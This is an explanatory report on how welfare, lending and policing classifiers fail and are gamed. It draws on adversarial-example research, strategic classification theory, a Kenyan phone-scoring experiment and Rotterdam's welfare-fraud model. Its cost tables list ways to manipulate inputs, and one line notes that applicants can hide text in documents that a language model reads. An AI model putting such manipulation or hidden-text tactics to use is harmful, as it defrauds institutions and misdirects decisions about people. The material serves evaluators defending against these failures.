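# Testing AI Classifiers for Welfare, Policing and Lending: How They Are Exploited, How They Fail, and What to Check Before Deployment

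## How a classifier takes part in a decision about a person

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, usually by computing a score for each case and comparing it with a threshold. Welfare agencies use classifiers to choose which claims to investigate, lenders use them to accept or refuse applicants, and some police forces use them to decide where to patrol. The model rarely makes the whole decision. It selects cases, and an official or a fixed rule then acts on the selection. When the model is wrong, much of the harm falls on the people it selects, and an average accuracy figure can hide how it fails. Some people learn what changes the score and use that knowledge to manipulate it. The score can also change because of a detail irrelevant to the decision, even when nobody is trying to cheat.

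France's family-benefit funds, the Caisses d'allocations familiales (CAF), run such a model on live claims, and enough about it is public to follow a case through. (British and American welfare agencies have newer systems on trial.)

### One claim, from record to consequence

A hypothetical claimant works part-time as a cleaner, has two children, and receives housing benefit and a top-up to her wages. Every quarter she confirms her income on a declaration that the fund now pre-fills. CAF (2026) reports that 96% of pre-filled declarations go through without a request for changes. Her record consists of her declarations and what the fund already holds about her.

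The model takes a fixed list of features rather than reading the record as a caseworker would. Each feature is one input about a person, such as income or number of children. According to the October minutes of CAF's ethics committee (CAF, 2025), the version then under test used 17 features, including some about the household, its income and its benefits. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, read the source code of the two models in use between 2010 and 2018 and found about forty inputs, including how often a claimant logged in to the website and how long ago she last came to the reception desk. These two inputs may well be predictive, but they have no bearing on whether her claim is correct.

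The model computes a score from the features. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose, using invented weights, that the cleaner's total starts at −4 and gains 1.2 because her income changed last quarter, 0.8 because her landlord reports a different rent, and 0.5 for each of her two benefits. The total is −1.0, and 1/(1 + e^1.0) gives a score of 0.27. If the threshold is 0.25, the model flags her. With one benefit instead of two, she would score 0.18 and would not be flagged. An agency can set the threshold so that the model flags only as many people as its investigators can handle. A legal complaint on the website of ANAS, the French social workers' association, describes a system in France that computes a new risk score every month and also uses data about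 partners and children.

A flag leads to an investigation. According to CAF (2026), an officer normally checks everything that can be checked, not just one benefit, and a case can also reach the officer without a score, through an anomaly in the data or a report from a third party. The cleaner may then have to repay money or learn that the fund owes her some. If the officer finds nothing, she has still spent time on the investigation and probably worried about it.

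What the officer writes down can become a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The choice of label matters because the same label can cover both honest mistakes and lies. The French model looks for files at risk of large overpayments, according to CAF's explanatory note, and an overpayment is not the same thing as fraud. Members of the ethics committee asked why some people seemed to face several checks a year. The fund answered, in the June minutes published by CAF (2025), that claimants can make a mistake each quarter when they update their income.

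In lending, the label is whether a borrower repaid, and the lender refuses applicants with bad scores or charges them more. No officer then checks whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

In policing, the model may score a street or a district instead of a person, and police send patrols to places with high scores. The model is usually trained to predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where officers were already looking.

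In welfare, policing and lending, a classifier's output changes what happens to a person. For this reason, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that evaluators should treat a prediction used by an institution as an intervention and study its effects on decisions and outcomes, because a model can predict well without helping anyone.

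### What the error rates mean

Suppose an agency uses a model to score 10,000 claimants, 5% of whom have a wrong claim. That 5% is the base rate, the share of the scored population that actually has the predicted outcome. The model flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct claim | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
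| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The 950 are false positives, people the model flags who do not have the predicted outcome. The false positive rate is their share of everybody with a correct claim, 950 out of 9,500, or 10%. The hit rate, or precision, is the share of flagged people with a wrong claim, 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%. So about 70% of the people flagged had correct claims. The 10% and the 70% are both correct, but they divide the same 950 people by different totals. A supplier who quotes only the 10% leaves out how often investigators will be sent to someone whose claim is correct.

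Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the model classifies 8,950 people (89.5%) correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would classify 95% correctly. The model does improve on random selection, in which an officer would find 5 wrong claims in every hundred files, compared with about 30 in every hundred on the flagged list. Whether this sixfold gain justifies 950 needless investigations depends on how an investigation affects a household.

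The hit rate also moves with the base rate, even when the model stays the same. If b is the base rate, c the share of wrong claims caught and f the false positive rate, then

hit rate = b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·f).

With a base rate of 1% the example model flags 80 people rightly and 990 wrongly, and the hit rate drops to 7.5%.

A similar drop occurred in Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions used a model to choose housing benefit claims for review. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the department justified the national roll-out with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases involved the wrong amount of benefit. The Guardian reported from official figures that, over three years of real use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, more than 200,000 people were investigated for no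 good reason, and the checks on them cost about £4.4m. A model with the example's catch rate and false positive rate would have a hit rate of two-thirds if 20% of claims were wrong, and of one-third if about 6% were. A pilot on riskier claims than usual could therefore produce the whole drop without any change in the model. It is unclear whether that happened here, but anyone who judges a pilot should ask for its base rate.

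### Where the adversarial example comes from

The error rates described so far are averages over many people. In separate work on image recognition, researchers studied how small a change can turn a single correct answer into a wrong one.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network give a label of their choice. They found one for every sample they tried. Changes that a viewer could hardly see made the network label photographs of quite different things "ostrich". They called these pictures "adversarial examples", meaning inputs altered slightly so that a model changes its answer although the correct answer has not changed. On handwritten digits, random noise was far less effective, even at about sixteen times the strength of the adversarial change. It left the images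 barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, compared with none of the adversarial ones. Many of the adversarial examples also worked on other networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the same kind of weighted sum that produced the cleaner's score. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, each shift adds a little to the total. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total grows by ε·m·n. An image has thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see add up to a large change in the total. They tested this on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Simpler models can therefore have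 this weakness as well as deep neural networks, which matters for agencies that prefer simpler models because they assume they are safer.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the weights point in such odd directions because those directions are useful. The paper uses "feature" to mean a pattern computed from the whole image, rather than a single input. Let y be the correct class, +1 or −1, and f(x) the strength of a pattern in image x. The pattern is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. Some useful patterns are not robust. They predict the class well, but an attacker can break them with a slight change to the image, and they look like noise to a person. Training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage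 a model from using them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which researchers altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, with dogs under "cat", for example. The researchers trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it scored 63.3% when they had chosen the false labels at random and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The new classifier could only have beaten guessing by learning from the slight alterations, so these must have carried real information about the classes.

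Later work has supported this result but narrowed the explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with similar success (62.0% and 33.4%), but also identified adversarial examples that exploit no such pattern and are blind spots of one particular trained model. Random crops, flips and similar changes restored the correct answer in about 86% of these blind spots, against under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the brittle patterns lose most of their value when a model learns by methods that need no labels, and concluded that they are closer to shortcuts than to real properties of the images. The patterns can sometimes be meaningful to people, and *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*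 (2023) describes frog-like shapes that appear when the alterations computed for several networks are averaged. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) adds another cause, which is that the network packs more concepts into its internal representation than there is room for, so changing one disturbs others.

This distinction matters to an evaluator because retraining may remove a model's blind spot, though it may also create another elsewhere. If the problem is a brittle pattern in the data, the agency's next model will probably rely on it too.

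### What changes when the input is a record

The image-research standard of a change "invisible to the eye" doesn't apply to a row in a database, because an official can read every field and a changed figure looks as plausible as the one it replaced. The size of the change is not much help either. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual distance measures from image research make sense only if all inputs are numbers on a common scale. Without a common scale, one more euro of income and one more child both count as a change of one.

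They argue that a false record can be detected because its fields are inconsistent. Body mass index has to match height and weight, and the instalment on a loan application has to match the amount and the term. These rules, called domain constraints, limit an attacker in a way that pixels do not, and so do fields that can't be edited, such as date of birth. A short record also leaves less room for many tiny changes to add up. For equal weights and shifts, the sum ε·m·n is about 46 times larger for a 784-pixel digit than for a record with 17 features. The danger with records therefore comes more from large changes to a few fields.

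A deeper difference is that the fields of a record are claims about a person's life, and the correct decision may change when they do. Anyone can look at an altered photograph of a panda and confirm that it still shows a panda. If the cleaner's hours really fall, her entitlement changes and the agency should want a new score. If she logs in to the website more often because she has heard that this lowers the score, her entitlement stays the same. This is gaming: changing one's features to get a better decision without changing what the decision should depend on. She can also misreport her income, or type 1,850 instead of 1,580. In every case the model receives a number, and the number alone does not show whether it came from a real change, gaming, a false report or a typing error.

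Finally, unlike the panda, a claimant has a stake in how she is labelled, and her landlord or a former partner may have one too.

### Three kinds of adversarial outcome

For these reasons, the notion of an adversarial example is too narrow for welfare, policing and lending. This report uses the wider term "adversarial outcome" to mean a wrong decision that someone can cause on purpose, or that a change irrelevant to the merits of the case causes by accident. Adversarial outcomes take three forms.

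**The scored person exploits the model.** Itzhakev and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who raises her reported income just enough to cross the threshold and keeps the other figures consistent with it. The lender bears the first loss, but honest applicants may be harmed later if the lender responds with stricter terms for everyone.

**Someone else can use the model against the person it scores.** The French funds already open checks after reports from third parties. If a model also used the number of these reports as a feature, a hostile neighbour could raise a claimant's score by sending a few, and the claimant might never learn why the officer came. Tests that look only for cheating by claimants will miss this, because the claimant is the victim.

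**A model can fail even when nobody attacks it.** Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients in hospital. The British housing benefit model and the model Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for investigation also failed without an attack. Another failure of this kind is brittleness, the tendency of a decision to flip under small changes that should not matter, such as a rounded rent or two digits in the wrong order.

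The same field can be wrong for three reasons. An applicant can deliberately misstate her income, an employer can report it falsely out of spite, or a payroll clerk can misreport it by mistake.

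## Listing who can change which inputs, and at what cost

An evaluator can work out in advance who could make a wrong entry, though she can seldom tell from the entry itself who made it. This should be the first check, because it needs no test data or access to the model beyond its list of features, and it shows which changes are worth testing later.

The output is a table with one row per feature. Each row records who supplies the value, who else can alter it, what a change costs in money, time and risk of punishment, how the institution verifies the value, and what the person changing it gains. Others who can alter a value include the official who types the entry, a broker who fills in forms for a commission, a relative who knows the password and an anonymous informant. The two examples below cover a hypothetical consumer loan and the cleaner's benefit claim. Their costs are guesses, like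 those an evaluator would write down first and correct later.

| Loan feature | Who supplies it | Who else can alter it | Cost of a change | Verification | What the changer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Applicant | Broker, employer | Nothing to type a figure, perhaps 50 euros for a forged payslip | Payslip or bank statement, perhaps only for a sample | The loan, or the broker's commission |
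| Time in current job | Applicant | Broker, friend posing as the employer | One phone call | Call to the employer | The loan |
| Debts elsewhere | Credit bureau | Another lender, through a late or mistaken entry | High, unless the applicant borrows where nobody reports it | Bureau record | A lower interest rate |
| Number of credit cards | Credit bureau | Relative who adds her to an account | An hour and perhaps a 20-euro fee | Bureau record | A higher score |
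| Savings balance | Applicant's bank | Relative who lends her money for a week | Low, if somebody has the money | Balance over several months | A higher credit limit |
| Phone use | Lender's app | Anyone holding the phone | Cents for a text, more for a call | The app's own log | A higher credit limit |

| Benefit feature | Who supplies it | Who else can alter it | Cost of a change | Verification | What the changer gains |
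|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly income | Employer, then the claimant confirms | Payroll clerk, official who corrects entries | Low for cash work, high for wages on a payroll | Match with tax data | A larger payment |
| Children at home | Claimant | Other parent, official | Low on paper, high if the agency asks the school | School or civil registry | A larger payment |
| Rent | Claimant and landlord | Official | Low if the landlord agrees to a false lease | Lease, landlord's return | A larger payment, which the landlord may share |
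| Partner in the household | Claimant | Former partner, neighbour | Low to conceal, one phone call to allege | Home visit, shared bills | Money for the claimant, revenge for an accuser |
| Website logins | Agency's server | Relative or adviser with her password | A few minutes | Server log, which does not show the reason | Fewer checks |
| Reports from third parties | Neighbour, anonymous caller | Official who logs the report | One phone call | An investigation | Trouble for the claimant |

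The verification column is easy to misread because a verified input can still mislead the lender. A credit bureau can confirm that an applicant holds five cards, for example. But *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) points out that if a bank's model values having several cards, people may take out more of them without becoming more creditworthy. The card count is then accurate but no longer indicates what it did in the training data, which came from people who had no reason to collect cards.

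Caseworkers, brokers and welfare advisers may know tricks that the developers don't, so the evaluator should interview them before filling in the costs. If a language model reads uploaded documents, she should add a row for them, since an applicant can hide text in them. Software can also compute which combination of changes across several rows has the lowest total cost.

She can then sort the rows by points gained per euro. Suppose a 20-euro card adds 15 points and a 50-euro forged payslip adds 20. The card adds 0.75 points per euro and the payslip 0.4, and only the payslip carries a risk of prosecution, so the number of cards is the more urgent problem.

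### When a false entry pays

The theory of strategic classification uses the cost and gain columns. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two players. An institution publishes a classifier, and a person with record x may then change it to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). She changes it only if the gain from a better decision exceeds that cost. The institution wants the right decision for the original record x, but sees only x′. The paper's example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because this number predicts success. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books.

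Suppose a lender's threshold is 600, which is also the score above which lending makes sense on honest records. If faking a point costs 10 euros and the loan is worth 500 euros to the applicant, she can afford up to 50 faked points, so everyone with an honest score of 550 or more gets the loan. (An applicant at exactly 550 breaks even. Hardt and colleagues assume that she doesn't fake the points, while *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) assumes that she does.) An evaluator could look for this pattern in past applications, where the scores between 550 and 599 would empty out and pile up at 600. Real data would be less tidy, and a pile at 600 could have an innocent cause, such as branch staff helping applicants complete their paperwork.

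The lender notices the bad loans and raises the threshold to 650. Now only people with an honest score of at least 600 can afford to reach it, so the lender again accepts exactly the people it wanted. But an applicant with an honest score of 649 must now buy one point for 10 euros, and one with a score of 600 must buy fifty for 500 euros, the full value of the loan to her. If there is one applicant at each score from 600 to 649, they pay 12,750 euros in total, an average of 255 each, for loans they already merited. Anyone in this group who refuses to fake gets no loan.

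The lender's accuracy figure doesn't show any of this, because the institution's payoff in Hardt and colleagues' game counts only correct decisions. An evaluator should also ask for the amount a qualified applicant has to spend to be accepted.

The higher threshold also separates people who are nearly identical. An applicant at 599 would have to spend 510 euros on faking, so she gives up and the lender refuses her, while an applicant at 600 can still get the loan. Zuo and Khalili prove that, under fairly general conditions, any fixed threshold that separates applicants at all creates a jump of this kind. They propose drawing the threshold at random. If it were equally likely to fall anywhere between 625 and 675, and applicants learned it before deciding whether to fake, the person at 600 would get the loan 50% of the time and the person at 599 would get it 48% of the time. This removes the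 jump, but two applicants with the same record can receive different answers, which a lender would find hard to defend to the one it refused.

Checking the entries is a more direct remedy. Suppose the lender investigates a share p of applications, always detects a fake, and a detected faker loses the loan and a further 1,000 euros. Faking d points then pays only if

(1 − p)·500 − p·1,000 − 10d > 0.

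If the lender checks one application in ten, a faker's reach falls from 50 points to 35. If it checks one in three, faking is never worthwhile, and the lender can leave the threshold at 600 without burdening honest applicants. The basic game has no such checks, and audit risk is the missing lever in the title of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026). Real checks miss some fakes, so an evaluator should multiply p, the probability of a check, by the share of fakes that investigators catch.

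Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, used a mathematical model of many lenders and applicants who keep adapting to each other. Lenders choose a low, medium or high threshold, good applicants choose whether to spend money on their application, and bad applicants choose between faking and improving. Lenders tended to drift towards the high threshold, at which only good applicants who pay extra are approved. Better detection of faking reduced these costs. The model contains no data from real lenders, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

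### Telling gaming from improvement

Changing a record to get a better decision is not always gaming. An applicant who pays off a debt to get a loan also becomes a better credit risk. For each row, the evaluator can ask whether the change would alter the correct decision. Savings that stay in the account would, but an unused card or money that a cousin lends her for a week would not. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a change is gaming. In a 2018 survey by FSD Kenya, people in Kenya and Tanzania gave qualifying for a larger loan as one of their top five reasons for saving in digital accounts, so even real savings can have a strategic motive.

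Benefit claimants usually have nothing to improve, because entitlement depends on circumstances, not merit. The useful equivalent of improvement is keeping their records correct, so lowering the risk score of claimants who promptly report a change of income rewards something the agency wants.

Rewarding improvement is difficult when faking is cheaper. In a one-off decision, a person who cares only about the result takes the cheapest route across the threshold. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, show that repeated decisions can change this, since a person who has really improved need not start from nothing next time. Let a point of improvement cost c⁺ and a faked point c⁻. Let γ be the share of an improvement that survives until the next decision, and β the weight she gives to the next period compared with the present one. She never chooses improvement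 if

(1 − βγ)·c⁺ > c⁻.

With c⁺ = 20 euros, c⁻ = 10 euros, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the left side is 3.80 euros. This is below c⁻, so improvement can be the better choice, provided the lender's thresholds also suit the applicants. If only half of the improvement lasts (γ = 0.5), the left side rises to 11 euros, and the applicant fakes or does nothing, whatever thresholds the lender sets. Lenders could apply the idea by starting with a small loan and offering a larger one after repayment, though the paper tests the idea only by mathematics and simulation.

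### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

Most of this theory assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested how real people respond. Lenders in Kenya already use phone records to score borrowers, and an estimated 27% of adults there had an outstanding digital loan at the time of the study. The researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones, but not what they said or wrote, and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead.

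For the first weeks, the researchers recorded how people normally used their phones, without paying them for any behaviour. In later weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. From the responses, they estimated what it costs people to change each behaviour. Outgoing calls cost about 17 times as much to manipulate as outgoing texts. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varies, were harder to manipulate than simple averages. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

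In the loan example, if a skilled applicant pays 4 euros for each faked point instead of 10, she can afford 125 points and reach the raised threshold of 650 from 525. The lender then accepts her and refuses a better borrower, an honest applicant at 620 who doesn't know how to fake points.

The researchers then used the measured costs to build a "strategy-robust" rule. They assumed that the cost of a change grows with the square of its size. For a single feature with weight β and cost ½·k·d² for a change of size d, a person who knows the rule changes the feature by d = β/k. This raises her score by β²/k, so doubling the weight on a feature quadruples the false gain. The robust method fits the weights to people's predicted behaviour once the rule is in force, rather than to their behaviour when nothing is at stake, as a standard method does. It therefore puts less weight on features that are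 cheap to change. In the rule for predicting income, for example, the weight on outgoing texts shrank from −0.395 to −0.107 cents per text, while the weight on outgoing calls fell only from 0.625 to 0.542.

In the last stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were, say, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned either the standard or the robust rule, and either kept it secret or showed its weights and an earnings calculator. The typical prediction errors, averaged over three targets (income, intelligence and phone activity), were as follows:

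| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the error of the standard rule by 23%. The disclosed robust rule did only 8% worse than the secret standard rule, but 13% worse than its own secret version. In a revised analysis, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) estimated that disclosure increased error by 23% with the standard rule and 9.3% with the robust rule, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

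The direction of the result seems solid, but a lender should not use the percentages. The two disclosed cells in the table are based on 252 and 216 person-weeks, and phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income to begin with. The people in the study were also seeking a week's reward rather than a loan they would have to repay.

Few agencies could afford such an experiment to fill in a cost column. Björkegren and colleagues also tried a cheaper method. They asked 177 people, including researchers, local staff and online workers in the United States, to predict how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The predictions implied costs that were too low but correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs. An evaluator who asks informed people can therefore put some trust in how they rank the rows by cost, but less in the amounts they give.

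### Officials and informants

A household can usually alter only its own record, whereas an official can alter hundreds. Colombia uses a poverty score called SISBEN to decide who qualifies for social programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), as summarised by Björkegren and colleagues, estimated that manipulation after local officials learned how the score worked was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also mention anecdotes of families who moved or hid their possessions, or borrowed and lent children, to look poorer, but these don't show how often households do such things.

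In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led households to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey.

The table needs separate costs for the claimant and the official, because they face different risks and want different things. An official may want a bribe, votes for the mayor or simply to help a family he knows. Niehaus and colleagues (2013) found that when officials are corruptible, adding poverty indicators can make targeting worse, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. If a model has forty inputs, an insider can adjust any of them, so an auditor has to check them all.

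To check whether officials are editing inputs to change outcomes, an evaluator needs a log of every edit, with the old value, the new value, the time and the user. She can compare how often each official's edits move a case across the threshold. If the rate is 2% for the office but 15% for one official, someone should reread his files. He may just handle appeals, where corrections are expected to change outcomes.

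An informant needs even less access than an official. With only one benefit, the cleaner had a total of −1.5, and the model did not flag her. Suppose the agency adds a feature that raises the total by 0.6 for each third-party report. One call from a hostile neighbour then raises her total to −0.9 and her score to 0.29, above the threshold of 0.25. The call takes the neighbour a few minutes, and fines for false declarations won't deter him, because he has declared nothing.

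The evaluator can test for this by removing the reports from the data, scoring everyone again and counting the people who drop off the list. These people are under investigation because somebody complained and the model treated the complaint as evidence. If past investigations of this kind rarely found anything, the agency should remove reports from the model's inputs. The agency can still read serious reports, but an officer should judge them by their content. Even if the model keeps using reports, repeated calls from one person should not count as several independent ones.

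### Whether to keep the criteria secret

Lenders and agencies often respond to the risk of manipulation by keeping secret how the model works. The Kenya experiment offers some support for this. People who did not know the income rule tended to guess wrong, making fewer calls and sending more texts when the rule rewarded the opposite, although these estimates are too noisy to prove much. If a model relies on features people can easily change, secrecy keeps errors down while it lasts.

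The classifier's rule may not stay secret for long. Hardt and colleagues point out that information can leak and that outsiders can often reconstruct a classifier from its decisions. Some people also learn more about the rule than others. Efthymiou and colleagues model applicants who infer the rule from what happened to people in their own group, so what a person learns depends on whom she knows. Brokers and insiders have seen more decisions than any honest first-time applicant, and in Colombia the people who knew the rule were officials.

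Keeping the rule secret can even increase the number of mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), a theoretical paper, compares applicants who see the current rule with applicants who respond to an average of past rules. An applicant who knows the rule and can't satisfy it leaves her record alone, but one who is guessing may alter it anyway, and the lender then learns from a false record. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ here measures how slowly people forget old rules (a factor of 10 for γ = 0.9), or by the number of different honest records that can be made to look like the same one. An ordinary lender may do much better.

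Institutions that keep a rule secret often retrain it when people work it out. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how this can fail, a standard model had a squared error of 0.27 on honest behaviour and 3,961 once people responded to it. One round of retraining cut the error to 626, but it took about a thousand rounds to come close to the 1.94 that the robust rule achieved immediately. Couto and colleagues also found that faster retraining can lead to a state in which gaming by unqualified applicants prevails.

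Disclosure also has benefits. A claimant who knows which changes she has to report will make fewer honest mistakes, and a refused borrower who learns what would have got her accepted can work on it. In simulations by Couto and colleagues, such advice steered applicants towards improvement even when the lender could not detect every fake. Partial disclosure is also possible, such as publishing the features without their weights, or telling each refused applicant only what she would need to change.

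For public benefits and lending, the better default is to publish the criteria and design the model as if everyone also knew the weights. Agencies have more reason to keep secret which files they will check at random. In Chile, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) found that stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could teach vendors how the inspections worked and so help them evade the ban.

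An institution can estimate in advance how much accuracy it would lose through disclosure, but should allow for a wide error in the estimate. Björkegren and colleagues predicted from their measured costs that disclosure would add at most $0.15 to the average error, and it actually added $0.31. A simpler test is to ask, for each feature in the table, what would happen if a newspaper printed its weight tomorrow. A feature that would become useless within a month is probably already useless against the brokers and officials who know its weight today.

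## Checking what the training data and labels teach the model

A model can flag the wrong people even if nobody manipulates its inputs, because it repeats the patterns in its training cases, including accidental ones. After listing the inputs, the evaluator should examine the training cases before trusting any accuracy figure, since the supplier has usually calculated it on similar cases.

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model shows what such a check can find. The city pays welfare to about 30,000 people, and from 2017 to 2021 it used the model to help choose whom to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city later took over and rebuilt it every year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the version used in 2020 and 2021, according to its *Methodology*. The city released the code and eventually the model. It refused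 to release the training data, but accidentally left real rows, without names, in a file of charts. The journalists never received the labels.

Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, a series of small decision trees in which each tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It had 500 trees, each with up to nine questions, and used 315 features. It added up the values from all the trees and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 people near the top each year. Some only had to show bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

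### What event the label records

The label in what Rotterdam called its fraud model covered much more than fraud. According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms, the label recorded whether past payments had matched the recipient's situation. Under that wording, even an underpayment might count as a violation. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), written with Lighthouse Reports, adds that the city itself attributed many violations to the requirement to report small changes immediately, through a process that many recipients don't understand.

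People who hide a job have little in common with people who misread a form, but the label "violation" covers both. If 80 of every 100 violations are honest mistakes, the model mostly learns to predict who has trouble with forms. Weak Dutch may well predict that trouble, but this doesn't mean that people with weak Dutch cheat more. The agency would do better to call the score a risk of incorrect payment and offer help before sending an investigator.

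To check the label, the evaluator can draw 100 positive cases at random and have two caseworkers independently sort them into concealment, honest mistake, agency error and underpayment. If the caseworkers often disagree, the files don't support a label as specific as "fraud". The evaluator should also ask whether a 5-euro error counts the same as a 5,000-euro one, and how thorough an investigation has to be before the agency records that it found nothing.

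### How the cases came to be labelled

The training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated. About half of them had a violation on record, compared with about 21% of the recipients the city had selected at random. The gap arose because the city had also selected people using anonymous tips, themed checks (all men in one postcode, for example) and earlier versions of the model.

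An inflated violation rate in the training data is fairly easy to correct if it is the only problem. The evaluator converts a score into odds, multiplies them by the true odds of a violation (0.21/0.79) and divides by the odds in the training data (0.50/0.50). A score of 0.56 then converts back to a risk of about 25%. The correction doesn't change the ranking, so a city that investigates the top 1,000 would pick the same people.

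The ranking itself goes wrong when the city selected different groups for investigation in different ways. Suppose 20% of both men and women have a violation. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It investigates 1,000 women after tips, which are right half the time, and finds 500. A model trained on these cases learns that women are two and a half times as likely as men to break the rules. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED describe this mechanism as a possibility, because the city declined to give details of how it selected the people in the data.

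Testing the model on held-out cases does not reveal the error. Rotterdam tested its model on past investigations that it had kept out of training, according to *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021), a set of parliamentary questions with the government's answers. In the example above, half of the held-out women would also have a violation, so the false pattern would look correct in the test.

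The evaluator should ask for a column that shows how each case was selected, and compare violation rates by group within each selection method. If the column doesn't exist, she should accept test results only from cases the agency is known to have chosen at random.

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), a privacy assessment, proposed going further by training the city's next model only on people selected at random over the previous five years. It also states that the officer who investigates a case does not know how the person was selected. This helps because an officer who knows that a model flagged someone may search harder and find more.

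Random selection produces a smaller data set. If the city investigated 1,000 people at random each year, five years would yield 5,000 cases and about 1,050 violations, compared with more than 6,000 violations in the old data. The smaller set would probably still be better, but random selection could not settle every objection. In September, Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) said that it had paused development, and according to the Algorithm Register it later stopped because it could not rule out bias through features related to origin, such as language skills. Amsterdam got as far as trying a similar model on live applications.

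### Whether the training cases resemble the people scored

People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, but the training set included only 52 of them. A representative training set of the same size would have included about 880. Yet the city's evaluation ranked age as the most important feature, with nearly three times the influence of the next one.

Suppose 26 of the 52 had a violation. Even if the city had chosen them at random, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. With 880 people, the margin would be about 3 points. Any finer distinction the trees make is based on even fewer people. For example, splitting the 52 evenly by gender and parenthood would leave 13 in each group.

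The high scores of young people may not rest on these 52 alone. When Lighthouse Reports set everyone's age to different values, scores fell as age rose across the whole range, with averages between 0.559 and 0.45. A tree splits people at cut-off ages, so it can put a 22-year-old in the same branch as people in their thirties and give her a value based mostly on them. Either way, the city had very little evidence about the group its model rated most suspicious.

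To find such gaps, the evaluator can make a table with one row per group and columns for the group's share of the people to be scored, its share of the training data, and its number of positive labels. The number of positive labels matters because the model can't learn what a violation in a group looks like from only four examples, even if the group has 500 cases. She should add rows for combinations such as young parents, and for people who joined the scheme after the training data end.

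### Which features carry the score

The evaluator should take the list of features from the model itself rather than from official descriptions of it. According to the English version of Rotterdam's register entry, a machine translation, the algorithm did not process age or health status. Yet the model that Lighthouse Reports examined used age more than any other feature, and its inputs also covered mental health. In the parliamentary answers, the city maintained that the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality, but they included gender.

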